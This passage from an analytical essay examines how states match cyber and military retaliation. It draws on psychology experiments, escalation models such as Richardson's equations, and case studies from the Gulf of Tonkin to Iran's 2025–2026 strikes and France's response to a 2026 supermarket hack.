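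Keysar and colleagues also reported that taking tends to escalate, but later work limits that finding. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Culture and Patterns of Reciprocity*, had 232 pairs of American and Singaporean students play four rounds of the giving or taking game for small sums of real money. In the taking game, the Singaporean pairs took more from each other as the rounds went on, while the American pairs stayed level. In the giving game, the Americans became more generous and the Singaporeans did not change significantly.

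A second experiment with eight rounds compared American students with students in Hong Kong. The American pairs again showed no escalation in taking. The Hong Kong pairs did escalate, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.059).

Deng and colleagues think that people who concentrate on avoiding losses become more anxious and react more strongly to taking, and that this outlook is more common in East Asia. In a third experiment they induced the different outlooks within one culture and found the same pattern. But neither of the first two experiments had many more than 50 pairs from any one place in its taking game, and all the players were students. That is far too little evidence to predict how Singapore or the United States would respond to an attack, though it is enough to cast doubt on the idea that taking escalates everywhere. Deng and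 colleagues did not set out to retest the separate finding that people judge taking more harshly than giving when the outcome is the same, and their results don't undermine it.

### One injury, two accounts

People in real quarrels often disagree about which act they are answering, unlike the two sides in the finger experiment, who agreed on which press they were answering. *Victim and Perpetrator Accounts of Interpersonal Conflict* (Baumeister, Stillwell and Wotman, 1990) collected people's stories about a time when somebody had angered them and a time when they had angered somebody else. When writing as victims, people tended to describe a long series of provocations and harm that was still going on. When writing as perpetrators, they tended to describe a single incident that was now over, and they often thought the victim had overreacted.

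The same people wrote both kinds of story, so the difference can't come from victims and perpetrators being different kinds of people. But the stories were about different events, and people may choose to write about their milder offences and their worse injuries. Stillwell and Baumeister addressed this objection in a 1997 experiment by having everyone read the same story about a broken promise between students, then retell it as either the victim or the perpetrator. The two groups distorted the story to a similar extent, in opposite directions.

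The difference appears early in life. Wainryb, Brehl and Matwin (2005), in *Being Hurt and Hurting Others*, asked 112 children, from preschool to about 16 years old, for one story about being hurt and one about hurting someone else. The two kinds of story were equally long and detailed. As victims, the children mostly described their own experience. As perpetrators, they shifted between their own experience and that of the child they had hurt, so it would be wrong to assume that perpetrators see the incident differently only because they ignore the victim.

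Two governments that divide up events in this way will disagree about the size of the harm before they consider any exchange rate. A similar disagreement arose in the Oil Platforms case, where the United States counted a series of Iranian attacks and the judges counted one mine. The state whose port was closed might count three earlier intrusions as part of the injury, while the hackers' government might count only the four-day closure. If *h* covers four incidents for the victim but only one for the attacker, a response the victim regards as equal will look too large to the attacker. The gap can be wider if some of the earlier provocations were secret.

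### Officials and their staff

The people in these experiments were voters, students and children, none of whom was deciding how a state should retaliate. Officials have more experience and can ask their staff for estimates. That might correct some of the errors, though not all equally.

The problem with the dollar scale comes from the lack of a reference point, so it probably affects officials too. Experienced American judges used to give very different prison terms for similar crimes, and Congress responded with sentencing guidelines. Schkade and colleagues see this as the same problem, since years in prison also start at zero and allow great discretion at the top. They suggest that judges who have seen many cases may develop their own reference point. A president has much less chance to develop one, because few presidents deal with more than one or two attacks of a given kind.

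Some evidence also suggests that political office does not change people's reactions much. Joshua Kertzer compared experiments that researchers had run on both political elites and ordinary citizens, and reported in 2022 that the two groups usually responded in similar ways. The experiments covered many kinds of political decision, so they are only indirect evidence about how officials match one harm with another.

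Staff are most useful for measuring the harm, as the 2019 casualty estimate showed. But intelligence staff can also reinforce the victim's point of view, since their job is to record what the adversary has done. And a president can't learn from a casualty estimate how many deaths, if any, would match the loss of a drone.

The jury experiments suggest an easy precaution. Before anyone proposes a target, each adviser could privately rate how serious the attack was and how severe the response should be. If the ratings are close but the proposed strikes are far apart, the advisers disagree mainly about how to translate the ratings into strikes, and more argument about how badly the adversary behaved is unlikely to settle that.

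## How mismatched judgements compound, and how large the answer should be

Suppose the advisers do agree on a strike that they all regard as equal to the port closure. The hackers' government then has to decide what would equal the strike, and it will use its own exchange rate. If the two rates differ, the conflict can escalate even when each government responds with what it considers an exact match.

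### Exact matches that grow

Some simple algebra shows how. It is only an illustration, since nobody has measured these quantities for real governments.

State A attacks state B in cyberspace and does harm of size *c*. B thinks one unit of cyber harm equals *β* units of physical harm, so it answers with a physical strike of size *βc*. A thinks one unit of cyber harm equals *α* units of physical harm. To A, the strike is worth (*β*/*α*)*c* in cyber harm, so A answers with a cyberattack of that size. Each further round of strike and reply multiplies the size of A's attack by *β*/*α*. The attacks grow if *β* is larger than *α*, shrink if it is smaller, and stay the same size if the two are equal.

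In the port example, suppose the injured state thinks $100 million of port closures equals two radar stations, while the hacking state thinks it equals one. The first closure costs $300 million, so the injured state destroys six stations. The hacking state values those at $600 million and closes ports until it has done that much damage. The injured state then destroys twelve stations, and the damage keeps doubling each round. The hacking state's fourth attack does $2.4 billion of damage, even though neither government has ever retaliated with more than it thought it had received.

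This growth comes from the disagreement between the two governments, not from putting a high value on hacking. If both thought $100 million of closure equalled twenty stations, the first strike would be enormous, but the exchange would then stay level.

Whether the exchange grows also depends on which government uses which method. Suppose the two governments keep the same views but swap methods, so that the original hacker does the bombing. It destroys six stations, and its opponent answers with $300 million of port closures, which the bomber regards as worth only three stations. The exchange now halves on each round trip. This assumes that each government judges hacking and bombing the same way, whoever suffers them. If each gives extra weight to the kind of harm it suffers, as the experiments on victims and perpetrators suggest, the exchange will grow either way.

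When both sides retaliate within one domain, their conversion rates don't matter because neither has to convert anything. A single crossing between domains doesn't sustain escalation either. If the hacking state responds to the loss of six radar stations by destroying six of its opponent's, the exchange continues at six. The hacking state still thinks its opponent doubled the stakes, but the doubling isn't repeated.

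Matching by feel can make the multiplier larger. Suppose, as in the invented example of the square root, that a closure has to cost four times as much to feel twice as serious. The attacker thinks a $100 million closure matches one radar station, and its opponent thinks it matches two. When two stations blow up, the attacker wants a closure that feels twice as serious as the first. That closure costs $400 million, so a twofold disagreement about stations has led to a fourfold rise in cost.

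### How much restraint it takes

Two more quantities make the model more psychologically realistic. Suppose each side overestimates the blow it receives by a factor *b* and responds with a fraction *g* of what it considers an equal response. Each move then multiplies the size of the retaliation by an extra factor of *gb*. A round trip has two moves, so its multiplier is *g*²*b*²(*β*/*α*). The exchange dies down only if this multiplier is below 1.

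There is no known value of *b* for ministers, so I use 1.38 as a placeholder, from the 38 per cent rise per turn in the finger-pressing experiment. *g* then has to be below about 0.72 if the exchange rates are equal, or below about 0.51 if *β*/*α* is 2. The table shows the size of the first attacker's strike after three round trips, if its first strike had a size of 100.

| Each answer, as a share of perceived parity | Equal exchange rates | *β*/*α* = 2 |
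|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 691 | 5,525 |
| 80 per cent | 181 | 1,448 |
| 70 per cent | 81 | 650 |
| 50 per cent | 11 | 86 |

An exchange can do a great deal of damage even as it dies down. At 70 per cent with equal rates, each of the first attacker's strikes is about 93 per cent as large as its previous one, and if nobody stopped the exchange, those strikes would eventually add up to about 15 times the original strike. At 50 per cent, the total would be less than twice the original.

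These fractions are less generous than they sound. A state that sees every injury as 38 per cent larger than it is, and answers with 72 per cent of what it sees, returns almost exactly what it received. If both sides use the same rate, the restraint only undoes the exaggeration. If their rates differ, they also need to compromise. Even without any perception error, the port's owner thinks six stations would match the closure, while the hackers' government thinks three would. The exchange stays level if both sides use the geometric mean of their rates, which here gives about 4.2 stations. Four would be slightly on the safe side, provided the other government makes a similar concession when its turn comes.

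If it doesn't, one side can still end the exchange alone, since only the product of the two fractions matters. But with *b* at 1.38 and an opponent who insists on full parity, the restrained side must answer with less than about 53 per cent of perceived parity when rates are equal, and less than about 26 per cent when *β*/*α* is 2. A cabinet seems very unlikely to agree to the second figure after a week of setbacks.

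Anyone using this formula could easily count one bias twice. If researchers asked officials in the injured state how many radar stations equal the closure, the answer would already include any tendency to exaggerate their own injury, which would inflate *β*. Multiplying by *b* would add the same exaggeration again. If that tendency explained all of a twofold gap between the rates, *b* should be 1, and the limit on *g* would be about 0.71 instead of 0.51.

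An error belongs in *b* if it would also appear between two acts of the same kind. Lin (2021) gives a likely example in *Responding to Fischerkeller on Initiative Persistence*. Lin observes that the United States has adopted an assertive strategy in cyberspace without reconciling it with a willingness to accept similar Chinese efforts. Both countries would be hacking, so comparing their acts requires no exchange rate between domains, yet the same act seems to weigh more when the other side does it.

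### Richardson's equations

The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker who wanted to understand the causes of war, worked out much of this for arms races and published his equations in 1939. With the letters changed to avoid a clash with the ones above, they are:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *mx* + *p*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *ny* + *q*

Here *x* and *y* are the two countries' levels of armament, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which those levels change. The terms *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's weapons, and *m* and *n* measure how strongly cost and fatigue hold it back. The terms *p* and *q* measure each country's standing grievances, and are negative if it is content.

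The race settles down if *mn* is greater than *kl*. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, describe this as a contest between economic self-restraint and mutual fear. Leaving grievances aside, the first country is satisfied when *x* equals (*k*/*m*)*y*, and the second when *y* equals (*l*/*n*)*x*. One reaction followed by the other multiplies armaments by *kl*/*mn*, which plays the same role here as *g*²*b*²(*β*/*α*) does in the condition for retaliation above.

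Richardson's model includes grievances, *p* and *q*, which the retaliation model lacks. When these are above zero, even a stable pair of countries never gets down to zero weapons. If *m*, *n*, *p* and *q* are all 1, and *k* and *l* are both 0.5, each country settles at an armament level of 2. If *k* and *l* are 0.9, each settles at 10, although the race is still stable. A modest grievance can therefore sustain a lot of hostility indefinitely when a rivalry is close to the limit of stability. Relations between the major cyber powers look more like this than like a feud that fades to nothing.

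Faria and Martynyuk studied what happens when countries react late. They found that even if restraint outweighs fear, the balance gives way to widening swings once the delay passes a critical length, a third of what Hill had calculated earlier. In the symmetrical case, with *k* and *l* at 0.5 and time measured in years, the critical delay is just over a year. But their equations also make each country slow to notice its own costs. If countries noticed those costs at once, late news about a rival would not destabilise the race by itself. The result is therefore a reason to worry about slow governments in general, more than about a state that takes six months to trace a hack.

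### Tit-for-tat when players make mistakes

Tit-for-tat matches the other player's last move exactly, which leaves no margin for error. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other punishes it, the first punishes the punishment, and they keep taking turns defecting until another accident, which may restore cooperation or lock them into mutual defection. Per Molander showed in 1985 that, however rare the accidents, two such players do no better in the long run than if they chose each move by tossing a coin. With the payoffs from Axelrod's tournaments, each averages 2.25 points a round instead of the 3 they would get from steady cooperation.

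The damage is at least bounded, because every defection is the same size. In a conflict with graded responses, an error can also grow with each round of retaliation.

A generous version of tit-for-tat lets some defections pass. With Axelrod's payoffs, Molander's best rate is one in three, since an opponent who expects more forgiveness can profit by defecting every other round. In evolutionary simulations that Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund published in 1992, a version with about this much generosity took over the population, though only after strict tit-for-tat had eliminated the players who would have exploited it. Forgiving a third of defections makes the average answer two-thirds of parity. This is close to the 0.72 above only by coincidence, since one figure comes from a game's payoffs and the other from measurements on people's fingers. Generosity also works differently in the game, where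 forgiving one defection ends the feud outright.

In another version, contrite tit for tat, a player who has defected by mistake accepts the punishment and doesn't hit back. Jianzhong Wu and Robert Axelrod found in 1995 that it did very well when they added random errors to a tournament. But a contrite player has to know that it made the mistake. In the exchange-rate model, both governments believe that they matched exactly, so neither thinks it has made one.

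Healey and Snyder (2026), in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, doubt that tit-for-tat fits cyber rivalry at all, because each side thinks its own moves acceptable and the other's treacherous. According to American intelligence, Vladimir Putin interfered in the 2016 US election partly because he took the Panama Papers leak and the Olympic doping scandal for American operations against Russia. If Washington was behind neither, the size of the original attack was zero, and multiplying it by any value of *b* still gives zero. Richardson's model would have to account for the interference through grievances instead. Healey and Snyder also point out that one government can play several games at once. The American military might let an ordinary act of Chinese espionage pass while the Justice Department indicts the spies and the Treasury sanctions them. Each department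 may think its own response moderate, but Beijing can judge them as a single, larger response.

### The case for hitting back at least as hard

Many strategists think a smaller answer may bring another attack rather than the smaller reply assumed in the algebra. Lieberman, who has written on deterrence in the Middle East, argues that an adversary that keeps seeing signals of restraint may conclude that escalation carries little risk, even against a much stronger opponent. The American think tank NIPP (2024) complains of senior officers in war games who say they are showing strength by exhibiting restraint. In one exercise, an aggressor used a few low-yield nuclear weapons against an American partner, and the officers chose neither to escalate nor to respond in kind. The exercise is evidence about the officers, but it cannot settle what a real aggressor would have done next.

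The better argument for a large answer is that it can deter an attacker who doubts any answer will come. Suppose closing the port is worth $150 million to the attacker, who expects a reply only one time in three. A reply that costs the attacker $300 million, equal to the damage it did, has an expected cost of only $100 million, so the attack still pays. To deter it, the reply would have to cost the attacker more than $450 million, or one and a half times the damage.

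A reply rate of one in three is realistic, at least for cyber replies. In a 2019 paper for the Cato Institute, Valeriano and Jensen counted 272 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016, of which 89 drew a cyber response within a year.

A state in this position could make its replies larger or more certain. If three attacks in four drew a reply, a cost of $210 million, or 70 per cent of parity, would be enough to deter. Greater certainty is the better choice where a government can manage it, because it deters without escalating the exchange, but it is hard to achieve in cyberspace, where the victim may not know who attacked. The NDU Press advice to punish slightly more than the initial act looks cautious beside a reply of one and a half times parity, but it works badly if both sides follow it. If each reply is 10 per cent larger than the act before it, the seventh is nearly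 twice the size of the initial act, even without any bias or difference in rates.

### Does aggression deter or provoke?

Laboratory evidence gives the deterrence side some support. In *Does Aggression Deter or Invite Reciprocal Behavior?*, Benard, Berg and Mize had American students play 35 rounds of a contest over 50 points. A player could challenge for the whole prize or defer. If both deferred, they got 15 points each, and if both challenged, the winner took 50 and the loser lost 100. Players could also pay to raise their chance of winning a fight. A computer played the partners, though the students believed they were playing each other. Some of these partners always challenged and some always deferred.

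The researchers varied the price of the extra fighting power, and the table shows how often students challenged each kind of partner:

| Price of extra power | Partner had deferred last time | Partner had challenged last time |
|---|---|---|
| 75 points | 58 per cent | 46 per cent |
| 25 points (first study) | 73 per cent | 70 per cent |
| 25 points (second study) | 60 per cent | 55 per cent |
| 10 points | 85 per cent | 70 per cent |

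Aggression deterred people when power was very expensive or very cheap, and made no statistically significant difference in between. The researchers had expected cheap power to lead to revenge, but students did not challenge aggressive partners more than deferential ones in any condition. Further analysis suggested that the apparent deterrence at 10 points arose mainly because students became readier to pick on partners who had deferred.

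That last detail is a problem for anyone recommending restraint. But students in the second study who faced a price of 25 points bought extra power more often after a challenge (37 per cent of the time) than after deference (26 per cent). They armed without attacking, which is the reaction Richardson described.

The game had no half-sized challenge, so it can't show whether answering at 70 per cent of parity is safer than answering in full. Benard and colleagues also suggest that a contest for points may not produce enough moral outrage to prompt revenge.

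In *Tying The Adversary's Hands*, Cho (2018) argues that a provocative act can make an adversary more willing to escalate by arousing anger and a concern for honour. Cho tested the idea with a survey experiment and traced it in China's war with India in 1962 and its border conflict with the Soviet Union in 1969. American officials had the same worry during the Cuban missile crisis, when Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, preferred a naval blockade partly because a sudden air strike might provoke the Soviets. If Cho is right, *b* isn't constant, because a harsher answer would make the other side see its injury as larger still. A government that raises *g* to strengthen deterrence may therefore raise *b* as well.

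### Why most cyber exchanges stay small

Cyber conflict has so far produced fewer spirals than we would expect if unequal judgements compounded easily. Of the 89 operations in the Cato Institute data that drew a cyber reply, 54 drew only a mild one, such as defacing a website. Most of the other replies were American counterstrikes after repeated Russian and Chinese intrusions. Replies tended to be no more severe than the original operation, and none reached the levels that imply death or sustained national damage. As of 2020, no state was known to have answered another state's cyberattack with armed force, according to Healey and Jervis's *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020). The nearest case was an Israeli air strike on a hacking unit belonging to Hamas, which is not a state, and the building had been emptied after a warning.

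Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan, who study escalation in cyberspace, attribute the lack of escalation to the nature of cyber tools. A state may not have access to a suitable target when it wants to retaliate, the effects are uncertain and usually limited, and using a tool can expose it. Most cyberattacks also do modest damage, so they rarely seem to justify a missile strike.

These findings are good evidence that hacking has not usually led to more hacking, but weaker evidence about retaliation that crosses domains. Valeriano and Jensen counted only replies in cyberspace, leaving out sanctions and indictments. Under the algebra, we would expect little growth within one domain anyway, because the exchange rates cancel. More than half of the operations were espionage, which states may put up with, and the count leaves out secret operations.

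Most of the crossings the Cato Institute paper mentions ran from other domains into cyberspace. After Turkey shot down a Russian warplane, hackers flooded Turkish banks and government websites with traffic. That seems a mild answer to the loss of an aircraft, and if both sides saw it that way, the exchange would have become less severe. In another case, the 2019 cyber operation against Iran, Healey and Jervis credit Trump with correctly anticipating that Iran would not answer violently.

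Exchanges can also look restrained on average even when a few escalate dangerously. Suppose every move has one chance in three of drawing a reply, regardless of earlier moves. Only about one attack in 80 would lead to four replies in a row. But at full parity, with *b* at 1.38 and *β*/*α* at 2, those four replies would turn a $300 million closure into one costing about $4.4 billion. A researcher looking at the average would still see restraint, because nearly every exchange would stop early.

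The chance of a reply is unlikely to stay at one in three during a crisis. Healey and Jervis argue that cyber operations relieve pressure when states are broadly at peace, because they let leaders act without killing anyone. In an acute crisis, the same operations are easier to misread and can set off a feedback loop. If so, evidence from quiet years is a poor guide to how states would respond in a crisis.

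### The 2026 dispute over persistent engagement

Since 2018, the United States has moved away from choosing a reply to each cyberattack. Under a strategy called persistent engagement, US Cyber Command operates continuously against foreign hackers. The political scientists Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett, who supplied the theory behind it, argue in The National Interest's *Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace Is a Strategic Imperative* that security depends on seizing and keeping the initiative. A state that follows this advice has no particular injury to match, so parity no longer applies. Limits are supposed to emerge from repeated contact, much as Schelling's tacit bargains did. A review for the Lowy Institute quotes the theory's claim that cyberspace is "macro-resilient (and thus stable)".

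Healey and Snyder attacked the claim of stability in September 2026. They write that a stable system needs negative feedback, like a thermostat, and that they see none in cyberspace. Eight years of persistent engagement have produced no obvious fall in the number or severity of state attacks. They think the restraint so far may just reflect the long absence of war between great powers. They also distinguish rivals who each want a good share of the benefits from rivals who each want to dominate. The second kind may hold back for now because escalation would do them too much harm, but they aren't aiming for parity, and American officials increasingly talk of dominance.

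Their best example of a drop in attacks came from outside the military. China drastically reduced its commercial espionage after the Obama administration made it a central issue in relations between the two countries. The United States had responded to hacking in a different domain, diplomacy, without trying to do equal harm.

In *A Rejoinder to Healey and Snyder*, Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett (2026) replied in October that critique could strengthen their theory, which they say is now part of many countries' cyber strategies. Its adoption doesn't show that it brings stability, but the lack of a visible fall in attacks doesn't refute it either, since attacks might have risen faster without it. Booth and Reddie (2026) make the general point in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* that the most successful deterrent threats leave no evidence. Advocates of restraint are hard to refute for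 the same reason, and they can't show which quiet months restraint produced.

### Thresholds, costs and stopping

The exchange-rate model treats harm as a smooth quantity, so bombing three radar stations instead of six counts as half the response. But the country being bombed may still see an attack on three stations as the start of a war. A state can therefore follow the formula and still cross a threshold on its first move. Thresholds can also limit escalation, because an exchange that is growing by the formula may stop just below a line that neither side wants to cross.

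Each round also uses up munitions, secret access and political support, so governments will probably answer with a smaller fraction of perceived parity as the exchange grows. With *b* at 1.38 and *β*/*α* at 2, the exchange would stop growing once both sides were answering at about 51 per cent of perceived parity, possibly at a size that both would have found appalling at the start.

The model's largest omission is that leaders can decide to stop. Richardson described people as following "their traditions, which are fixed, and their instincts, which are mechanical", and the algebra of retaliation makes the same assumption. Governments often don't behave that way. After direct attacks on its enemies, Iran has generally stood down for a time or kept pushing back elsewhere by less escalatory means, according to the Washington Institute. In the model, that is a *g* of zero, or close to it, which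 ends the exchange whatever the two sides' rates are. Stopping is easier when a government can tell its public that the last blow was a sufficient response, and when the other side understands that no more attacks are coming.

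## Making the match readable to the other side

An opponent sees the retaliation but has to guess the reasoning behind it. Thomas Schelling thought a government could make this easier by visibly tying its response to the provocation, for instance by hitting the base the attack came from. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he treated such a reprisal as punishment for breaking a rule, and wider military action as an attempt to change the rules. An opponent who can't tell which is happening may prepare for the wider action.

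### Schelling and the Gulf of Tonkin

On 2 August 1964, three North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer *Maddox* in the Gulf of Tonkin. President Johnson sent a protest and a second destroyer. Two nights later the ships reported another attack, and American aircraft bombed the torpedo boats' bases and an oil depot. Johnson told the country on television that the response would be "limited and fitting".

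According to an April 2024 essay in the New Statesman, Schelling admired the raids, calling them "appropriate" because they struck facilities connected with the attack and "neat" because they happened only once. Several days of raids on assorted targets would have looked like an excuse for a larger campaign. He also saw that a government may be tempted to welcome a provocation if the reprisal lets it convey a much broader threat.

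The second attack, on 4 August, never happened. The crews had misread their radar and sonar, and American intelligence had misread intercepted messages. The North Vietnamese knew they had attacked only on 2 August. To Hanoi, it looked as though the United States had answered a real clash with only a protest and then bombed North Vietnam for no reason. That autumn Hanoi began sending regular army units south, and by March 1965 the United States was bombing the North continuously.

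The false alarm didn't cause the war on its own, because both governments were already moving towards one. Johnson used the incident to get authority from Congress for wider military action, so a North Vietnamese official who suspected a pretext was partly right. But Schelling's test only works if both sides know what the provocation was, and the American planners had carefully connected their targets to an event that existed only in American reports.

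### Hitting the place the attack came from

Israel's bombing of a Hamas hacking unit in May 2019 passes Schelling's test about as well as a cross-domain response can. Israel said it had blocked a cyberattack by Hamas, the group that ran Gaza, and had then bombed the building where the hackers worked. In the Atlantic Council's *The 5×5* (2021), Gil Baram quotes press reports that this was the first time a country had answered a cyberattack with immediate military force during an active conflict.

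Israel's choice of target tied its air strike to Hamas's blocked cyberattack, but the two acts didn't match in harm. The cyberattack did no known damage, while the strike destroyed a building, though an empty one. It is almost impossible to tell how Hamas read this one strike, because militants in Gaza fired nearly 700 rockets that weekend and Israel hit about 350 targets, before a truce the next morning. Simon Handler, another contributor, points out that escalation was little concern because the two sides were already fighting. The bombing is therefore weak evidence about how a state at peace would respond to an air strike in return for a hack.

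India tried the same kind of link against a nuclear-armed neighbour. On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement and offered to cooperate with a neutral investigation. India first responded in a different domain, suspending the Indus Waters Treaty, the 1960 agreement that divides the rivers on which Pakistani farming depends. Pakistan warned that it would treat any diversion of its water as an act of war.

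On 7 May India struck nine sites that it called terrorist camps. Indian officials described the strikes as measured and non-escalatory and stressed that they had hit no military facilities. Pakistan reported 31 civilian deaths and said it had shot down five Indian aircraft. India's director of military operations later said his Pakistani counterpart had rebuffed his attempt to explain the strikes and told him to expect a severe response.

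The next day India accused Pakistan of launching drones and missiles at Indian bases, and struck air-defence radars in Pakistan. The Indian defence ministry said India had responded "in the same domain with same intensity". By 10 May the two countries were attacking each other's air bases, and that afternoon they agreed to a ceasefire.

India stated the equivalence about as clearly as a government can, but Pakistan still replied because the two governments disagreed about which act came first. India saw its strikes of 7 May as the response to the massacre. Pakistan denied responsibility for the massacre, so it counted the strikes, an attack on its territory, as the first act and believed it was its turn to respond. Better wording would not have resolved this disagreement. The fighting stopped after four days, but historians will have trouble deciding how much of that was due to the limits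 India had announced, the damage to the air bases or pressure from Washington.

### Fourteen missiles for fourteen bombs

Iran has worked harder than most states to make its responses readable. After the United States killed General Qasem Soleimani, who ran Iran's military operations abroad, in January 2020, Iran fired about a dozen ballistic missiles at two Iraqi bases housing American troops. Its foreign minister announced that Iran had "concluded" proportionate measures against a base used in the killing. The base commanders had advance warning, and the troops took shelter. Many suffered concussions but none died, and the United States did not strike back.

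The exchange stayed limited, but on the night of the missile attack, Iranian air defences on high alert mistook a Ukrainian airliner for a threat and shot it down. All 176 people aboard died, far more than either side had killed on purpose.

Iran's next attempt was harder to interpret. On 1 April 2024 an air strike that Israel didn't admit to killed seven Revolutionary Guard officers at Iran's consulate in Damascus. Late on 13 April Iran launched about 170 drones, 30 cruise missiles and 120 ballistic missiles at Israel. It said its main target was the base the Israeli aircraft had flown from, and told the UN Security Council that it considered the matter concluded. Israel and its partners stopped nearly all the drones and missiles. Five ballistic missiles hit the base, and shrapnel severely injured a seven-year-old girl, the only reported casualty.

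Iran launched some 320 weapons, of which fewer than 2 per cent hit the base. Whether this matched the Damascus strike depends on whether Israel judged the attack by its intent or its impact, a question the New Statesman raised that week. President Biden urged Israel to "take the win". Israel struck back anyway, with a small attack near Isfahan that it did not publicly claim and that Iranian officials played down.

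In June 2025, American B-2 aircraft dropped 14 bunker-busting bombs on Iranian nuclear sites, and two days later Iran fired 14 missiles at Al Udeid, a large American air base in Qatar, according to the Washington Institute's *Iran's Retaliation*. Iran's National Security Council announced that Iran had used as many missiles as the United States had used bombs, according to *Iran attacks US base in Qatar, Trump says time to make peace* (Steublen and Paton, 2025). Iran also said it had picked the base because it was outside populated areas, according to *Iran launches limited retaliation to U.S. attack on nuclear sites* (Rising, Gambrell and Lidman, 2025).

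Iran fired fourteen missiles to match fourteen American bombs, but the two attacks were equal only on the count that Iran chose. Each bomb weighed 30,000 pounds, many times as much as the warhead of any Iranian missile, and Iran's count left out the more than two dozen cruise missiles that the United States had fired at a site near Isfahan. American forces had already removed about 40 aircraft from Al Udeid, according to RFE/RL's *Iran's Attack On US Air Base In Qatar Highly Symbolic*, and nobody was hurt. The equal count was easy for anyone to understand, and it allowed Iran to do only a small fraction of the damage it had suffered without having to admit it. Iranian state television could call the attack "a mighty and successful response".

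President Trump called the response "very weak", thanked Iran for giving early notice, and suggested that it had now got the attack out of its system. Later that day he announced a ceasefire between Iran and Israel. Iran meant the strike as a response to the United States, but it aimed the missiles at the territory of Qatar, which had not bombed Iran. Qatar's foreign ministry reserved the right to respond in proportion to "this blatant aggression".

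### What happened to matching in 2026

The ceasefire lasted eight months, but the exchange at Al Udeid had not settled the disputes over Iran's uranium enrichment, missiles and navy. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. They attacked after Iran refused to end enrichment, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict With Iran*, and Trump's stated aims included destroying Iran's missile forces and navy.

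This time Iran didn't offer a count. It fired on American bases in five countries, on Israel, and on airports and oil facilities in the Gulf, and it effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. The United States responded with a naval blockade. CSIS's *Iran's War Strategy* describes Iran as abandoning calibrated retaliation for "unbridled escalation" to restore deterrence. A matching response would have been hard to define, since few people would accept anything as equivalent to the loss of a head of state.

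Some Iranians think the earlier restraint was a mistake. Iran Daily, a state-run newspaper, argued in May that Iran had given advance notice of its 2024 attack but its enemies had still struck repeatedly. Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) agrees that some observers took Iran's mild response in June 2025 for hesitation or a lack of capability, but argues that they were wrong because Iran was holding weapons back and studying how American and Israeli missile defences worked. Observers would have struggled to tell the difference at the time, because a state that warns its target and does no damage may be holding back or may lack better weapons.

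This does not establish that the mild response in 2025 invited the attack in 2026. Other events could also have contributed, since the nuclear talks had failed, Iran's allies had lost much of their strength, and the government had just killed thousands of protesters. It is also uncertain whether Iran changed its approach because it had learned a lesson. An analysis in Egypt Independent attributes the calibrated responses to Khamenei's own preference, so his death may explain the change.

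By June, it was often unclear what each strike was a response to. *Iran's new security doctrine and its old dilemma* (Vatanka, 2026) recounts that Israel bombed a suburb of Beirut, Iran fired missiles at Israel, and Israel struck Iran. Iranian statements increasingly treated an attack on Iran's allies as an attack on Iran, according to Dialogue Initiatives' *The Limits of Coercion*. Under that rule, Iran's missiles were a response to the bombing near Beirut, but a government that rejects the rule will see them as a first strike. The two sides stopped after Trump told them to "stop shooting".

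Iran then shot down an American Apache helicopter over the Strait of Hormuz. The United States carried out what it called "self-defense strikes", and Iran fired at American bases in Bahrain, Kuwait and Jordan, according to news summaries from the Council on Foreign Relations. The sequence was easy to follow until Trump said, before the second round of American strikes, that Iran would "pay the price" for stalled negotiations, as AP reported in *US launches new strikes on Iran, which fires back at Gulf states* (2026). A lost helicopter is a definite injury, so an Iranian official could estimate what the United States might consider a fair return for it, but nobody could estimate how much bombing Washington thought slow negotiations deserved.

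An interim deal in mid-June temporarily reduced the fighting. In July Iran ended several days of calm with an attack that did not follow a new American strike, as Al Lawati describes in *Why Iran chose to restart the fight after the US stopped firing*. In early December the two countries were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the spring, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026).

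### Sanctions in return for hacking

Sanctions and expulsions are public, so the other side can see them, but it may struggle to tell what they are for. In October 2016 the United States accused Russia of hacking American political organisations to interfere in the presidential election, and President Obama promised a "proportional" response. In December he sanctioned nine Russian organisations and individuals and expelled 35 diplomats. The White House announced these measures as a response to both the hacking and the harassment of American diplomats, without saying which measures answered which. Obama said more actions would follow, some of them secret. Limnéll, writing for INSS the following year, could not say what "proportional" had meant in practice.

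The sanctions were clearly linked to the hacking, because they named the Russian intelligence services that Washington held responsible. But Obama never said what harm the package was supposed to equal, and Russian officials could not know when it would be complete. American intelligence believed that Putin regarded the interference as an answer to earlier American operations. If he did, the package would have looked to him like a second American attack.

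Putin did not retaliate at first, apparently hoping for better relations under Trump. In July 2017, after Congress voted for more sanctions, Russia told the United States to cut its staff there to 455, the number it said Russia had in the United States. Washington then closed the Russian consulate in San Francisco, citing "the spirit of parity", and noted that each country now had three consulates. The two governments were now matching each other precisely in diplomats and buildings, which was a fairly safe way to quarrel but no longer had anything to do with hacking.

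France faces a similar choice. On the night of 11 October 2026, hackers took control of the refrigeration in about 700 French supermarkets, 7 per cent of the country's total. Temperatures reached 50°C for about six hours (ABC News, *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges*, 2026). The attack ruined food worth tens of millions of euros and started fires in at least 15 places. On 9 November French authorities attributed it to Shahid Kaveh, a hacking unit affiliated with the Revolutionary Guard. Iran denied responsibility (Matthews, *The secret cyber attack war is coming into the open*, 2026).

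France summoned the Iranian ambassador, and prosecutors sought arrest warrants for the unit's leader and two deputies. On 16 November Jean-Noël Barrot, the foreign minister, asked other EU governments to agree on a sanctions list within a month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *France accuses Iran of cyberattacks on supermarket fridges, seeks EU sanctions*. The proposed measures are travel bans and financial sanctions such as asset freezes, according to *Cyberattaques contre des supermarchés* on the French government website Vie publique.

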